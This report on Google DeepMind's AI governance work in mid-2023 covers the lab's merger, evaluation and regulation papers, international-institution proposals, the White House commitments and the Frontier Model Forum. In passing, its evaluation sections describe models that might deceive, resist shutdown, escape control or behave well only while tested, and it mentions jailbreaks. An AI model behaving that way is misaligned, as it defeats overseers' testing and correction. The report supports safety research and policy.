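# Google DeepMind and AI governance, July to September 2023

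## Google DeepMind in the summer of 2023

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory. Google created it on 20 April 2023 by merging the London company DeepMind with the Brain team of Google Research. From July to September, the laboratory's researchers published proposals for governing advanced AI. Google itself signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House and co-founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The British government, which was preparing an international summit on AI safety, dealt with Google DeepMind by name.

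A paper by Google DeepMind's researchers is a proposal that binds nobody, including Google, whereas a commitment signed by Google is a public promise by the company that owns the laboratory and sells what it builds.

### The merger and Gemini

DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis and colleagues launched in 2010, had built AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The Brain team had contributed to the Transformer, the network design used in most chatbots. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, wanted both groups in one unit backed by Google's computing power. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told employees that the merger would speed up progress and help them build more capable systems more safely.

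Speed was probably the more urgent motive. Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, told staff that they needed to work faster and to "simplify the way we make decisions". Alba and Love (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind in the AI race. Google may also have been sincerely interested in safety, but after the merger the people who reviewed the laboratory's models for risk worked inside the unit that had to produce Google's next flagship product.

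Hassabis became chief executive of the merged laboratory. Jeff Dean became Google's Chief Scientist, serving both Google Research and Google DeepMind and reporting to Pichai. A new Scientific Board under Koray Kavukcuoglu was to oversee the direction of research. Hassabis's note also named a vice-president of product, but nobody for safety or governance, for which DeepMind already had teams. (The leadership has since changed: in August 2026 Hassabis moved to a chairman's role and Kavukcuoglu took the lead, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026).)

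Dean's first project was a series of multimodal models, which handle images and other media as well as text. Google called its new multimodal model Gemini, and Pichai presented it at Google's developer conference on 10 May 2023. *100 things we announced at I/O 2023* (McHugh-Johnson, 2023) confirms the date. Gemini was "still in training", Google (2023) wrote in a summary of the speech, and would become available after fine-tuning and safety testing. Pichai gave no release date. At the time, Google's chatbot Bard and more than 25 products and features ran on the model PaLM 2.

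Gemini was not released during the quarter, so most of the summer's promises about testing and security concerned models that the public could not yet use. The laboratory openly acknowledged this in October in Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), a long answer to questions from the British government. It said that the new methods under discussion were unlikely to be needed for existing models, and that the aim was to have them ready for the next ones.

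### The vocabulary of 2023

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or beyond the capability of the best models released so far. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the obvious example that summer. Definitions varied. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) loosely defined a frontier model as one that was close to or above the average capability of the most capable existing models and differed from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. In its October response, Google DeepMind reserved the term for the coming generation of models, whose abilities it hoped would "far exceed" those of existing models. By that definition, Gemini might qualify but PaLM 2 would not. A promise about "frontier models" can therefore cover everything a company sells or nothing it has yet released, depending on the definition.

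A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could do serious harm, for example by helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Google DeepMind was working on one for manipulation, a game called "Make-me-say". In conversation, the model must get a person who does not know the game's aim to say a word chosen in advance. A model that often wins has some skill at steering people, but winning does not show whether it would try to steer them outside the game.

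Red-teaming means testing a system as an adversary would, by trying to make it fail or cause harm. At the DEF CON hacker convention in the summer of 2023, participants attacked models from several leading developers, for instance by trying to make them generate misinformation. Google DeepMind treats red-teaming as one kind of evaluation, and its definition includes open-ended exploration with no particular harm in mind.

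Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A thief with Gemini's weights could run Gemini on other computers, without Google's filters and monitoring. For the same reason, a developer who wants outside researchers to test a model may prefer structured access, which lets the researchers work with the model under controlled conditions without receiving the weights.

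A model card is a published document that describes a model's capabilities, limits, intended uses and safety tests. Google researchers helped create the format. The cards for PaLM and Gopher, two earlier language models, appeared in longer technical papers. In 2023 there was still no settled view on how much information a card should make public. Google DeepMind expected the format to change, perhaps with separate templates for internal and public use.

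### The laboratory's position in May 2023

Before the quarter began, Google DeepMind had already published a view of what could go wrong with AI and what developers should do about it. *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), posted on the laboratory's website on 25 May, presented a paper on evaluation. Ten of the paper's 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind. The others included staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, the laboratory's main competitors, as well as academics and independent researchers.

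General-purpose models pick up abilities in training that their developers did not intend and often did not foresee. Shevlane and colleagues therefore argued that a developer has to test a model for harm and cannot rely on its own good intentions. Existing tests covered matters such as bias, toxic language and truthfulness, but very few covered harm on the largest scale. They put that scale at tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order, such as the outbreak of a war between states.

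They proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities and for alignment. They listed nine capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge that it is a model, and whether it is under test) and self-proliferation (escaping its developer's control and sustaining copies of itself). The alignment tests would check whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully, for example by seeking power or resisting shutdown. They said developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. Releasing such a model would require very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence of good behaviour.

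The tests feed into decisions from before training until after release:

- Before a large training run, the developer tests smaller or earlier models and tries to forecast what the new one will be able to do.
- During training, it repeats the tests at regular intervals. Worrying results should lead it to delay or pause the run, change the training method, or settle for a weaker model.
- Before release, internal teams, outside researchers and independent auditors all examine the model, and the developer writes a risk assessment. Use inside the company, for instance as a coding assistant, may need the same check.
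- After release, access widens gradually, and the developer monitors the model and can restrict or withdraw it.

Shevlane and colleagues advised developers not to make firm promises to customers or investors about when a model would ship. Their recommendations to governments included mandatory external audits for highly capable models and rules making clear that models posing extreme risks should not be deployed.

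Much of the paper is about why the tests might fail. Researchers can miss a model's existing abilities. For example, GPT-3 had been in use for many months before anyone showed that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance. Some abilities emerge only at larger scale, which makes forecasts from small models less reliable. A model that recognises a test could behave well until the test ends. Alignment is harder to establish than ability, because a model's statement that it does not mind being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do if it could actually prevent the shutdown. Testing also creates risks. Rivals who learn of a strong result may rush to catch up, and a developer who trains a model to pass the tests makes them useless, much as Volkswagen did with emissions tests.

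The paper is a blueprint and reports no results from testing any model. It says that "sufficiently concerning" results should stop a training run, but the most awkward question, how concerning they must be, is left open. The developer keeps the decision unless a future regime gives an auditor or regulator a veto. Shevlane defended this approach in an interview with Fortune (2023), saying that tools have to come first because no safety standard can work without some way of finding out what a system can do. That seems right but incomplete. Google DeepMind did build more of the tools, and described a suite of evaluations, tried out on its own most advanced models, with particular emphasis on autonomous agents (Google DeepMind, 2024).

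In May 2023 Hassabis signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence stating that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He signed as chief executive of Google DeepMind, near the top of a list that also included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement gives no probability or date and contains no specific demands of the companies whose leaders signed it. After signing it, the head of Google's main AI laboratory could hardly dismiss extreme risk as an outsiders' worry, and it became fair to ask what the laboratory was doing about it.

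### Who did governance work inside the laboratory

Some staff studied how the world should govern AI, and others reviewed the laboratory's own models. The AGI Strategy and Governance Team did most of the research on governance. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.) Lewis Ho, lead author of *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), is listed in the paper's byline as a member. The team was probably the same group as DeepMind's earlier Long-term Strategy and Governance Team, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe led. In a job notice for that earlier team, *DeepMind is hiring Long-term Strategy & Governance researchers*, DeepMind sought people from fields such as international relations, economics, history and philosophy to map the risks and opportunities of advanced AI and recommend "norms, and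 institutional structures" for it. Dafoe later told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the team was "quite small".

In July 2023 the laboratory also collected outside opinion at a virtual roundtable on frontier AI, which it held with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *Skating to Where the Puck is Going* describes the roundtable.

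The Responsible Development and Innovation team handled the first stage of reviewing Google DeepMind's own models. According to the laboratory's October 2023 account, the team worked with researchers across the organisation to find out whether a model they wanted to build or update posed ethical or safety risks. If it might, the team and the model's developers wrote a standardised Ethics and Safety Assessment, which set out the specific risks and benefits, how they might arise and what the developers intended to do about them. They revised the assessment as the model developed and could consult outside experts, as they had before releasing AlphaFold's database of protein structures.

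The assessment then goes to the Responsibility and Safety Council, a rotating group of the laboratory's senior leaders that had been meeting for more than five years by then. The council reads it alongside the model's evaluation results and recommends whether development or deployment should go ahead, and it can attach conditions. It can also prompt new safeguards. Google DeepMind says the council contributed to SynthID, a tool that puts an invisible watermark in AI-generated images. Google has a separate body above the laboratory, the Responsible AI Council, where senior executives consider novel and high-risk cases.

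The review process had existed for years and reached models early enough to change them. But the council could only make recommendations, its members were the laboratory's own leaders, and the published account does not explain what happened when the council and a product team disagreed. The tests behind its advice were also incomplete. For language models already in use, they focused on content safety, fairness and inclusion, while tests for biosecurity, cybersecurity, manipulation and autonomous replication were still being developed. Shevlane and colleagues wanted independent auditors as well as internal review, and the laboratory had internal review but only the beginnings of external auditing.

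Google DeepMind (2025) still described the council as reviewing ethics and safety assessments. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, the council now works on extreme risks with a second body, the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google planned to move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of the laboratory and into its global affairs organisation, closer to its lobbyists, and that some employees feared for the team's independence. It is unclear how far that team overlaps with the one that wrote the assessments in 2023.

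### Events of July to September 2023

*Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023), published on 11 July, was the first of the quarter's public proposals. In its October response, Google DeepMind gives only a month or a season for some of the later events.

| Date in 2023 | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Google DeepMind | Presents its researchers' paper on international institutions for AI |
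| July | Google DeepMind | Holds a roundtable on frontier AI with CSET |
| 21 July | Google | Makes eight voluntary commitments at the White House, as do six other companies |
| 26 July | Google | Announces the Frontier Model Forum with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| August | Google DeepMind | Launches a test version of SynthID for some Google Cloud customers |
| Summer | Google | Announces the Digital Futures Project, with $20 million for outside research on responsible AI |
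| September | UK government | Asks Google DeepMind to set out its approach to seven areas of AI safety |

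## Papers on governing advanced AI

Google DeepMind presented the paper *International Institutions for Advanced AI* on 11 July. Three of its eleven authors worked at the laboratory: Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe. The other eight included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Miles Brundage of OpenAI and several scholars of international politics, among them Robert Trager and Duncan Snidal at Oxford.

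Public figures were already proposing AI institutions modelled on existing ones. Ho noted in a summary that August that the UN Secretary-General had discussed a body inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The chair of the UK's new AI taskforce had earlier suggested a project like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Ho and colleagues instead first asked which problems need international action, then what kind of organisation could provide it.

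### Why national rules might not be enough

Someone in one country can use a model built in another to write malicious software or look for a dangerous chemical. A state that regulates its own developers strictly is still exposed to models built elsewhere, and Ho and colleagues concluded that national regulation may fail to control the risks even at home. Governments that fear falling behind other countries also have a reason to regulate their own companies lightly. The number of possible developers may also grow, because the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, according to estimates cited in the paper.

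Countries with poor internet access, little computing power or few trained people may gain little from AI, and companies may not build for their needs. Conflicting national rules could also slow the spread of useful systems if developers refuse to export them to countries whose regulation they consider unsuitable.

The authors used these problems to derive eight functions that international bodies might perform, four concerning research and access and four concerning rules. They then assigned the functions to four possible bodies.

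| Group | Function | Existing efforts listed in 2023 | Possible body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and access | Conduct or support safety research | None | AI Safety Project |
| Research and access | Build consensus on opportunities and risks | OECD, Global Partnership on AI, G7, International Telecommunication Union | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Research and access | Develop frontier AI | None | Frontier AI Collaborative |
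| Research and access | Distribute AI and enable access to it | None | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Rules | Set safety standards | The standards bodies ISO and IEC | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Rules | Help countries apply the standards | None | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Rules | Monitor compliance | None | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Rules | Control inputs such as chips | Export controls on semiconductors | Advanced AI Governance Organization |

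The authors thought that shared standards would help to make AI safe, but only that monitoring and control of inputs might. They saw a clearer need for both where states compete and have a motive to undercut each other.

### Four possible bodies

The Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to assess the state of knowledge and report to governments. Some dangers of AI may call for joint action before any harm occurs, which governments will find difficult while experts disagree about whether the dangers are real. The commission's main precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has far more research to draw on. For a recent IPCC assessment, 234 scientists from 66 states used 14,000 papers, whereas there was little research on the risks of advanced AI. An AI commission might have to build up part of its own field, for instance by holding workshops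 and publishing research agendas.

The authors also worried that if governments nominated the Commission's experts, as they do for the IPCC, political interests could influence its findings, because the science of AI is less robust than climate science. Broad membership would make the Commission more legitimate but could make agreement harder. The authors suggested that a less formal advisory panel might keep up better with the technology.

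The Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they do. Its precedents are the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. International standard-setting is slow, and a model at the frontier one year can be outdated and widely available the next. The organisation would also have to separate the systems that need international control from those that billions of people already use.

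States would need a reason to join, and the precedents here are more encouraging. Many countries that are not full members of FATF follow its standards because they see an advantage in it. States also refuse flights from jurisdictions that lack ICAO certification. An AI organisation could likewise reserve access to technology or computing power for participants. A small group of like-minded states could decide faster but might struggle to enlist the others.

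The Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies that acquires or develops advanced AI and makes it available to countries that the market serves badly. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, similarly negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies for poorer countries. The Collaborative could also offer its technology as a reward for joining a safety agreement, or use it defensively, for example to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure.

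Ho and colleagues doubted that access to the technology would achieve much without education, infrastructure and local businesses able to use it. They also thought that a system powerful enough to defend a country against dangerous AI would probably be dangerous itself if stolen or misused, so the Collaborative might have to exclude some of the states it was meant to reach.

The AI Safety Project would bring together leading researchers and give them large amounts of computing power and access to companies' models to work on making AI reliable and harder to misuse. CERN and the fusion project ITER are precedents. One concern was that the Project would draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the models, though joint appointments might reduce that loss.

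Access was the harder problem, since a visiting researcher could copy a model's weights or learn how to reproduce it. The authors pointed out that outsiders can do much of the work on evaluations and red-teaming through an ordinary software interface. Research into a model's inner workings requires the weights, but may not require those of the newest and most sensitive model. This is a sensible way to narrow the dispute, though it leaves decisions about access to the companies, including the company that employed three of the authors.

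### Monitoring compliance, step by step

Monitoring is the clearest example of how much a stronger institution would require of its members. A hypothetical rule might require developers to test a smaller model for dangerous capabilities before they train a very large one.

The least intrusive method is self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement. Each government would report that its developers had run the tests, and perhaps register their large training runs. A government gives up little by agreeing to this because it controls what the report contains. For the same reason, other countries learn little from the report if that government wants to cheat.

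ICAO and FATF go further and examine how countries regulate. For AI, outside assessors could confirm that a country's law requires the tests and, in some cases, check whether the regulator enforces it. The government would have to let foreigners assess its officials and might face consequences if the assessment was unfavorable. But the developer would still deal only with its own regulator, so its code and model weights could stay where they were.

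The most intrusive method is to find large data centres and send inspectors into them, somewhat as the IAEA does at nuclear sites. Inspectors might catch a false report that less intrusive methods would miss. But a state would have to admit outsiders to buildings that hold its companies' most valuable secrets, and perhaps military ones. It might also fear that a rival was cheating at a hidden site. Ho and colleagues noted that negotiations over verification were fraught for the Chemical Weapons Convention and unsuccessful for the Biological Weapons Convention. Large AI projects are difficult to hide, however, because training an advanced model takes so much computing power. Automated checks might also let inspectors verify a training run without seeing its secrets.

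Ho and colleagues did not recommend a particular point on this scale or claim that their grouping of functions was the best one. They left open whether existing organisations could do the work, and suggested that the Commission and the Safety Project could be combined. Their July 2023 paper described what could go wrong with each body, but not which one to build first. Other researchers have divided the field differently. The literature review in LawAI's *International AI Institutions* covers seven models.

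### Regulation within countries

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described what international standards might contain and how national regulators might enforce them, mainly with the United States in mind. Barnhart was one of six lead authors, and Ho was among the other eighteen. Their co-authors included academics and staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, and being listed as an author did not imply agreement with every claim.

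"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Besides the unforeseen abilities that Shevlane and colleagues had described, it raised the concern that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use. Models can also spread beyond the people given access to them. Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its language model LLaMA in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

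The paper proposed that governments support experts, companies and civil society in writing safety standards. Regulators would also need to see what developers were doing, through disclosure rules, audits and whistleblower protection. To secure compliance, governments could begin with voluntary certification, then let an authority fine companies or bar them from the market, and finally require a licence to deploy a frontier model and possibly to develop one. The paper argued that self-regulation would probably be insufficient, but that licences for the models of 2023 might be excessive.

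In May, Shevlane and colleagues had left open how worrying a test result must be before a developer holds back a model. Anderljung and colleagues sketched an answer with four levels of risk:

- A chatbot that answers school-level biology questions needs no extra restrictions.
- An assistant that can digest the scientific literature but produces no new insights might need careful monitoring for about a year, because its risks are uncertain.
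- An assistant that helps to create vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would escape them, needs strong safeguards such as identity checks on users.
- A system that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture should stay unreleased, and the developer should consider deleting it.

These examples are easy to tell apart, but real models would often fall between them. The authors acknowledged that evaluation methods were immature and that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law.

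### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, August 2023) develops one version of the Governance Organization in detail. Ho is one of its twelve authors, but he is listed without an employer and the report does not represent the views of its authors' employers, so it is weak evidence of Google DeepMind's own position.

They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does, instead of companies or individual models. National regulators would apply the agreed standards to developers, and the organization would judge whether each country's system was good enough. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to them. The organization could make these trade rules a condition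 of certification, so a country that didn't enforce them would risk losing access to members' markets.

The plan addresses two of the difficulties that Ho and colleagues had raised. Trade gives countries a reason to join, and leaving inspections to national regulators protects trade secrets. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggested that a few major players could begin and that the trade rules would bring in the rest. That depends heavily on who begins, because a country with a large home market and its own chips could probably stay outside for a long time. Customs officers would also find it harder to trace the AI behind a product than to identify an aircraft's origin. The proposal excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

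### The July roundtable

According to Google DeepMind's *The Changing Landscape of AI*, the roundtable it held with CSET that month was one of nine with civil society organisations in 2023. *Exploring Risks at the AI Research Frontier* (2023), an account from PNNL, a US national laboratory, lists ten participants, including three from Google DeepMind, three from CSET and one from Microsoft. Jess Whittlestone, a lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, also took part.

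Several participants thought existing arrangements might leave too much of the responsibility for managing risk to industry. CSET reported that they wanted governments to have enough technical expertise to support independent audits, and did not regard private testing firms as a substitute. Suggestions for government included requiring companies to report dangerous capabilities and reducing the liability of those that disclosed problems responsibly. The second idea comes from cybersecurity, where companies disclose flaws so that others can fix them, but PNNL pointed out that nobody yet knows how to patch an AI system in the same way.

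### Criticism and replies

Critics of frontier regulation suspected that large developers were helping to design their own regulators in ways that would keep competitors out. The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, made this accusation against Google DeepMind in *Now gosh, yes, this does surprise, doesn't it?* It was responding to an article by Dorothy Chou, the laboratory's head of public affairs, rather than to the research papers. However, public affairs and research overlapped, as Ho and colleagues thanked Chou and Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, for discussion and input.

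Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argued more broadly against licensing and surveillance of AI models, which it said would concentrate power and could undo some of the gains of an open society. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, which drew on workshops held that summer, found the proposals for frontier regulation valuable but judged that none was "shovel-ready". It too warned that powerful incumbents could capture regulation.

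Anderljung and colleagues had anticipated much of this. They accepted that licences could centralise power and that regulators who rely on companies' expertise may come to favour industry. Their remedies included independent experts, waiting periods before regulators take industry jobs, financial support for smaller developers and action against abuses of market dominance. These would help, but governments still have to find people who can test frontier models, and CSET noted after the roundtable that expertise was concentrated in the private sector.

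The objection about competitors applies most strongly to licences, which can keep a small company out of the market, and much less to a scientific commission. Dependence on companies for knowledge and access would be a problem for nearly all of the proposed bodies.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Frontier AI Regulation*, one commenter called the proposed fines and public shaming "totally inadequate" for a technology that might threaten human survival. Another replied that no regime can guarantee perfect compliance, and that the aim was to have a regulatory process in place before such models existed. Opinions also differed on centralisation. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues that consolidating international governance is premature, and that many decentralised efforts suit such a fast-moving technology better.

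### Counterparts in 2026

The Commission on Frontier AI has the closest counterparts. After the UK's summit in November 2023, an international group of experts began work on what is now the International AI Safety Report, with full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Bengio, one of Ho's co-authors, chairs the report. His role does not show that the paper led to it, since people had been calling for an IPCC for AI since at least 2018.

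Researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) thought the report had achieved a lot quickly, but with a narrow scope and limited participation. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a separate Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members and a much broader political base. Ho and colleagues had expected a single commission to struggle to be both scientifically effective and widely representative, and governments now have two bodies, each better suited to one of those aims.

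The network of national AI institutes that nine countries and the EU launched in November 2024 is a looser counterpart to the AI Safety Project. The institutes can share methods and run joint tests, but each answers to its own government, and the network is not a common laboratory like CERN. The Frontier AI Collaborative has no obvious equivalent on the scale of Gavi.

No international organisation certifies countries' regulation of frontier AI or inspects their data centres. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, was still improvising its rules in the summer of 2026. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), an export-control order in June froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company then negotiated for two and a half weeks without an established procedure.

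In July, Hassabis proposed an American standards body, funded by the industry and answerable to the US government. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Later, every frontier model would have to pass the body's tests before entering the US market, whatever its country of origin. This resembles the trade condition in the certification plan of 2023, except that one country would set the condition.

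Hassabis wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board, but *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, repeated an old objection. It pointed out that the laboratories would be consulted on the tests and that the body would only "eventually" develop secret tests of its own.

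## Google's White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

On 21 July 2023, ten days after Google DeepMind presented its researchers' paper on international institutions, President Biden announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Kent Walker, president of global affairs, represented Google. Google made the commitments, but the most demanding of them would probably apply first to Gemini, the model Google DeepMind was building.

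### The eight commitments

All seven companies agreed to the same list, which the administration published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. They promised to:

1. red-team their models, using both their own staff and outsiders
2. work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and governments
3. protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders
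4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws
5. help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example through watermarks
6. report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short and how people should and should not use them
7. prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Under the red-teaming commitment, a company would draw on independent experts to test every major public release of a new model, with particular attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyberattacks; the effects of letting a model use tools or control physical systems; self-replication; and societal risks such as discrimination. Several of these match the dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues had listed in May. But the commitments set no standard that a model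 must meet in the tests. The preamble mentions a duty to make products safe before release, but none of the eight commitments requires a company to hold back a model that does badly.

The companies agreed to establish or join a forum where they could develop common safety standards and warn each other about new dangers, including attempts to get round safeguards. They also agreed to treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property, restrict access to staff who need it, keep the weights in a secure environment and run a programme to detect insider threats. These measures guard against theft and leaks, but they don't prevent a company from choosing to publish its weights.

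The public reports were to include safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose. The commitment set no deadline for a report, and the lack of a deadline became important in 2025.

### Which models the promises covered

Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave examples of models that a new one would have to surpass: GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. The promises about particular models therefore did not cover any model Google had on the market on the day of the announcement.

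The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the commitments cover every model stronger than GPT-4 and the other models named, even once that level of capability is ordinary. If it refers to the time of each release, a company must report on a new model only when it is stronger than everyone else's.

In September the White House announced that Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI had also made commitments. As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, this round differed in scope from July's. It covered models more powerful than the company's own most advanced existing model. A company whose new model beat its own previous best but not GPT-4 would therefore owe a report on it under the September wording, but not under July's. The change made sense for the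 newcomers, most of whom were unlikely to overtake GPT-4 and would otherwise have promised very little.

Neither round of commitments included penalties or any way to monitor what the companies did. The White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep to them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Biden's later executive order on AI has since been rescinded, but Wang and colleagues note that the commitments were never undone.

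Google called the day "a milestone in bringing the industry together" in its statement *Our commitment to advancing bold and responsible AI, together*. Most of the statement described work already under way, such as Google's 2018 AI Principles, a security framework and adversarial testing. Google also said it would join a red-teaming exercise at DEF CON the next month, soon build watermarking into its latest generative models, and publish regular progress reports. Because so much of this was already planned, it is hard to tell how much the commitments changed Google's behaviour.

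### The Frontier Model Forum

Five days later, on 26 July, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. Google later listed the forum as its first step towards the information-sharing commitment. The four companies had presumably been discussing it before they went to the White House, since five days is very little time to agree on aims and membership rules.

The joint statement, published by Anthropic (2023) among others, defined frontier models as large machine-learning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Membership was open to organisations that develop and deploy such models, show a strong commitment to their safety and are willing to contribute to joint work. The founders evidently meant companies working at the leading edge, but a literal reading of the definition excludes GPT-4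 and could exclude every applicant, because a frontier model becomes an existing model once a company deploys it. The founders also did not explain who would judge an applicant's commitment to safety.

The Forum aimed to advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with governments and others, and support applications that address society's biggest problems. For the first year it planned a public library of tests and benchmarks for frontier models, along with secure channels for companies and governments to exchange information about risks. An advisory board would guide its strategy. Walker said Google was excited to work with other leading companies, "sharing technical expertise to promote responsible AI innovation".

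Some observers saw the Forum as a lobbying group. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, quoted Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying. Fagan counted any attempt by an organisation to influence policy as lobbying, and assumed that nobody who approaches a policymaker is an altruist. The Forum fits that broad definition, since its founders openly hoped to contribute to the work of the G7 and the OECD. Fagan still expected lawmakers to make cautious use of the Forum, because the companies know things about their models that regulators cannot see. He thought policymakers were responsible for preventing undue influence. When Confino asked for comment, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft pointed to the press release, and Anthropic did not respond.

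Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024. It has since published technical reports on how companies can assess dangerous capabilities and put their safety frameworks into practice, and gives members a channel for sharing information about risks. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the members tell each other.

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google, two of the Forum's other three founders, on a version of the standards body that Hassabis had proposed in July, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers and investment firms. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the planned name and notes that the companies first wanted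 federal oversight. They now hope to launch the body without it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to people familiar with the plan cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. That would omit an important part of the model, because FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

### Google's first steps

Google's *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI*, published later in 2023, described the company's progress. The most concrete new product was SynthID, an image watermark that Google DeepMind had released as a test version in August. It addressed both halves of the fifth commitment because it can mark an image and later identify it as AI-generated. At first it worked only on images, although the commitment also covers audio.

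Google also took part in the red-teaming event at DEF CON, which drew more than 2,000 people. Alongside the event, Google invited 30 expert bug hunters to examine its public AI products in more technical depth. Hundreds of Google's own specialists held over 2,600 safety-focused conversations with a model at an internal event. This was useful practice, but the first commitment is mainly about testing more powerful models before their release, rather than finding flaws in products already on the market.

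For the fourth commitment, Google widened its existing bug bounty programme to reward people who report vulnerabilities in its AI systems. It cited more than $12 million in rewards from the previous year, but that figure predates the change and is not limited to AI. A year after the White House meeting, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who said that even a bounty with many exclusions arguably complies with the vague wording. Google's programme technically met the commitment, but it excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and cases where someone gets the model to help with misuse. These flaws are among the most relevant to the dangers the White House had listed.

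Google was least specific about securing model weights. It cited its general security framework and said it was developing internal standards and technical controls, but did not describe a programme for detecting insider threats.

### Google's score

Wang and colleagues carried out the most detailed check of the commitments. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to 16 companies: the 15 signatories of 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, leaving out press reports and leaks. Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately. They agreed in 75.6% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

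The average score was 53.3%. Google scored 76.7%, or 23 points out of 30, behind OpenAI (83.3%) and Anthropic (80.0%). Google and Anthropic differed by one indicator, which means little because the scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions.

| Commitment | Google's points | Why it lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 2 of 3 | Published tests did not cover system interaction and tool use |
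| Information sharing | 3 of 4 | No sustained channel to government found |
| Weight security | 1 of 3 | Nothing specific to Gemini on cybersecurity for weights or on insider threats |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 1 of 2 | Extended an existing bounty but did not set up a new one |
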